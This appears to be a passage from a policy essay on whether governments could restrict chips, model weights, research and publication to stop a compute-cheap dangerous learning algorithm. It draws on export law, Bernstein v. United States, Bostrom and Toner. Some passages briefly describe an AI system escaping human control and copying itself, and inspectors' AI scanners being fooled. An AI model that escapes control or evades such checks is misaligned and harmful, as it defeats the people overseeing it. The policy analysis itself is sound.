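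Companies that used to develop frontier models would face closer supervision. An AI system could scan all their code and report to inspectors only whether it contained forbidden research, which would protect commercial secrets. The inspectors would still need a way to verify that the companies had handed over all their code and that nobody had fooled the system.

Inspectors could also detect a secret group's algorithm when the group needs more compute. Suppose the group develops a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, then rents a large, monitored cluster to train a powerful model with it. Inspectors reviewing the training code could notice the unfamiliar method. This check would be effective if the algorithm needs a large computer, but not if the group could finish the training on its hidden chips.

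Governments would also keep track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many researchers matter overall, which is few enough for governments to interview many of them. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. From 1994, an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

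Scher estimates that a credible ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. If algorithms then improved in proportion to effort, a gain that now takes one year would take 10 to 100 years. But progress might not slow that much, because a lot of today's effort goes into building products and running enormous experiments, which a small group with an unfashionable idea doesn't need. A ban might also drive away the cautious researchers and leave the most determined ones.

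### Objections to restricting research

Many useful experiments are almost impossible to detect. About half of the innovations Barnett examined needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size in the world. But he argues that researchers still need big computers to find out which ideas keep working at scale. That is true of today's language models, but researchers would not need big computers to test a learner that shows its full ability on a small machine.

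AI systems could also do the research themselves, which would make watching human researchers much less useful. Scher sees one advantage in this, because constantly monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring people. Governments could let chips run only approved models, or limit how much computer code developers may use as training data to make models worse at AI research. But restrictions on monitored chips would not affect unmonitored ones, and similar technology has a poor record of preventing illegal copies of films.

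This objection has become stronger since the treaty appeared. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged it acceptable to leave existing models in use because those models weren't obviously able to speed up the development of superintelligence much. Since then an AI agent has improved Karpathy's training program, and models have discovered algorithms that researchers had failed to find for decades. A treaty signed now would have to restrict what people do with some existing models, including ones that thousands of people may already have downloaded.

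A ban could also stop a lot of innocent work. A better way to train a program that reads X-rays might improve language models too, and nobody can reliably predict which ideas will carry over. Even an algorithm for learning to drive in 30 hours, which the treaty seems to encourage, might be the general learner that Byrnes fears. Officials would have to choose between a narrow ban that missed such cases and a broad one that covered much of computer science. A ban could also stop some safety research, since understanding how a model works can help people make a better one.

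Scher warns that governments could use some of his methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues answer that uncontrolled development is a greater threat to freedom, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of a superintelligence. That is a good reason to accept some restrictions if superintelligence is close. If it is far off or will never arrive, the world would have built the means of repression for nothing. Courts, independent oversight and automatic checks that report only violations would reduce the risk of abuse but not remove it.

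Byrnes makes a more practical objection. He thinks researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results are the most likely to find the dangerous algorithm, and that governments are so unlikely to regulate them that discussing such regulation is a waste of time. He also worries that campaigns against large language models could help these researchers, who can present their own approach as the safer alternative.

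He is probably right that no government could find every such project, but a law can change a field without finding everyone who breaks it. Most researchers want a salary, colleagues and a legal career, and students go where there are jobs. For this reason, Scher and colleagues suggest that countries begin with funding and publication. They also mention the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. That example is only mildly encouraging, because the biologists expected to continue once they had safe laboratories, and governments relaxed most of the rules within a few years. Under the treaty, AI researchers would have to give up their main subject for much longer.

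Restrictions on research could delay the discovery of a short algorithm that needs little compute, perhaps by many years if finding it depends on a large community sharing ideas. They couldn't guarantee that nobody would find it.

### Publication, export law and free speech

A government could allow the research but try to stop the results from spreading. The United States has done this with nuclear weapons since 1946. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without access to any secrets. In 1979 the government used the Act to get a court order temporarily blocking a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law was compatible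 with free speech.

No comparable law makes AI algorithms secret as soon as someone discovers them. The closest substitute is export law, which covers technical knowledge as well as goods. If a technology is on the control list, an American company may need a licence to explain it to a foreign employee in its own office, because the law treats the conversation as an export to the employee's country.

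The main export rules don't apply to information that is already public, or to the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. This exemption protects universities, but it makes export law a poor way to stop someone from sharing an algorithm. A company may need permission to send a secret method abroad, while a researcher who publishes a similar method in a journal usually doesn't. The Reagan administration set out the same principle in 1985, saying that officials should classify federally funded fundamental research if it was too sensitive to publish, and otherwise not restrict it.

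Other countries have sometimes been stricter. In 2012 the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could publish experiments that made bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. It granted the licence, and the American journal *Science* published the paper.

The most relevant American case is Bernstein v. United States. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked whether he needed a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. The State Department classed it as a munition. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour by two votes to one. It held that the Constitution protects source code as speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. It found the licensing rules unlawful because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadlines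 and no proper review by a court.

Byrnes cites the encryption rules as controls that failed to stop an algorithm from spreading and that a court then struck down. The failure is hard to dispute, since strong encryption was soon available all over the world. But the appeals court withdrew its decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules in early 2000, and the rehearing never took place. The judges had also objected mainly to how the licensing system worked, so a narrower law with deadlines and a quick route to a judge might survive, particularly if the algorithm were much more dangerous than an encryption program.

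In a 2001 case about a program that unlocked DVDs, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting the program online. It reasoned that code performs a function as well as expressing ideas, and that the government may regulate the function. Weights might receive even less protection than source code, because nobody can learn an idea by reading trillions of numbers. A short algorithm explained in an ordinary paper would probably receive the most protection. If so, American law would make the algorithm harder to restrict than the weights, even though it is easier to copy.

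A ban on publication would also have to work in every country, since a single anonymous post could reveal the algorithm, as happened with RC4. Once an algorithm is public, a ban mostly affects people who obey the law. Publication rules are more useful when the recipe is long, because a leaked page would reveal only a small part of it, or when the algorithm needs many chips, because only a few groups could use what leaked.

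### Which controls would work

| Restriction | Short and cheap | Short but compute-hungry | Long recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Almost useless once people can train on hardware they own | Works well at first, then less each year as algorithms and hardware improve | Works if the recipe also needs many chips |
| Models | Little use, since others can train their own | Very useful, because stolen or published weights let people skip the training | Very useful for the same reason |
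| Research | Could delay the discovery, but nobody could verify it fully | Slows the fall in compute needed; large experiments are visible | Works best, since the work needs many people and a long time |
| Publication | Helps only until the first leak | Keeps the idea from a few rich rivals for a while | Slows copying, because each leak reveals only a part |

The table assumes that many countries cooperate. A single country's chip controls could still work for some time because the supply chain is concentrated, but its limits on research and publication might only move the work to other countries.

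The hardest case is a published algorithm that is short and needs little computing power. Restrictions on chips, models, research and publication would then have little effect, and a government determined to prevent the algorithm's use would have to monitor what people did with ordinary computers.

### If anyone could build a bomb

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines a similar problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. When Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that the materials for a bomb would be so hard to produce.

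Even if almost everyone refused to do it, a few people out of billions would want to. Bostrom concludes that civilisation would probably not survive such a discovery unless governments could prevent nearly every attempt and cooperate closely enough to do so in every country. In one possible system he describes, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, AI would search the recordings for signs of bomb-making, and officials would review anything suspicious. He doesn't recommend building this system and recognises that a tyrant could use it, but he argues that some possible inventions would leave only terrible choices.

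Partial enforcement might not be enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 groups could train a dangerous system and each had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 per cent a year. If enforcement stopped 90 per cent of the groups, the yearly chance would fall to about 10 per cent, but the chance over ten years would still be about 63 per cent. The same pattern holds whenever the risks are small and independent. Stopping most of the groups would probably delay a catastrophe, but lasting safety would require stopping almost all of them or making a catastrophe less likely in some other way.

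A learning algorithm that needed little computing power would differ from an easily made nuclear bomb in ways that might allow less extreme measures. Training would take days or weeks on a good processor, and governments could track new processors from the few factories that make them instead of monitoring everyone's movements. But tens of millions of suitable graphics cards are already in people's homes. The algorithm would also be useful to defenders, whereas owning a nuclear bomb doesn't protect a city from another one. However, an AI system that escaped human control could copy itself and keep causing harm, unlike a bomb, which explodes once.

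### Using the time to adapt

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that nonproliferation is the wrong basis for dealing with the misuse of AI. As a given capability gets cheaper, more people can reach it, so a government that insists on stopping them must control more hardware and watch more people. She thinks this would eventually require surveillance close to what Bostrom describes.

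She proposes making better use of what she calls adaptation buffers, the periods between a frontier developer first reaching a dangerous capability and that capability becoming widely available. If a new model could help people make biological weapons, for example, governments could use that period to require checks on DNA orders, watch for unusual outbreaks and prepare vaccines. If it could break into computer systems, companies could use it to find and fix their own flaws first. On this view, chip controls and secure weights are worth having because they lengthen the buffer, even though they can't last for ever.

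Scher and colleagues doubt that adaptation would be enough. They expect some AI-enabled weapons to be cheap to use and very hard to defend against, and think attackers could do great damage even where defenders would eventually win. They worry mainly about a superintelligence that escapes human control, and few of the measures against terrorists or criminals would help with that. Toner's case is strongest for misuse by people, where the defences are at least partly known.

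Adapting to a new AI capability after its discovery requires a buffer, meaning time before the capability spreads. The buffer is already short for today's language models, and a learning algorithm that needed little computing power from the start might leave no time to prepare after publication. Society would have to prepare before anyone found it, using defences that don't depend on knowing what the algorithm is. Examples include checking DNA orders, repairing old software and stockpiling protective equipment, which would also help against ordinary diseases and criminals if the algorithm never appeared.
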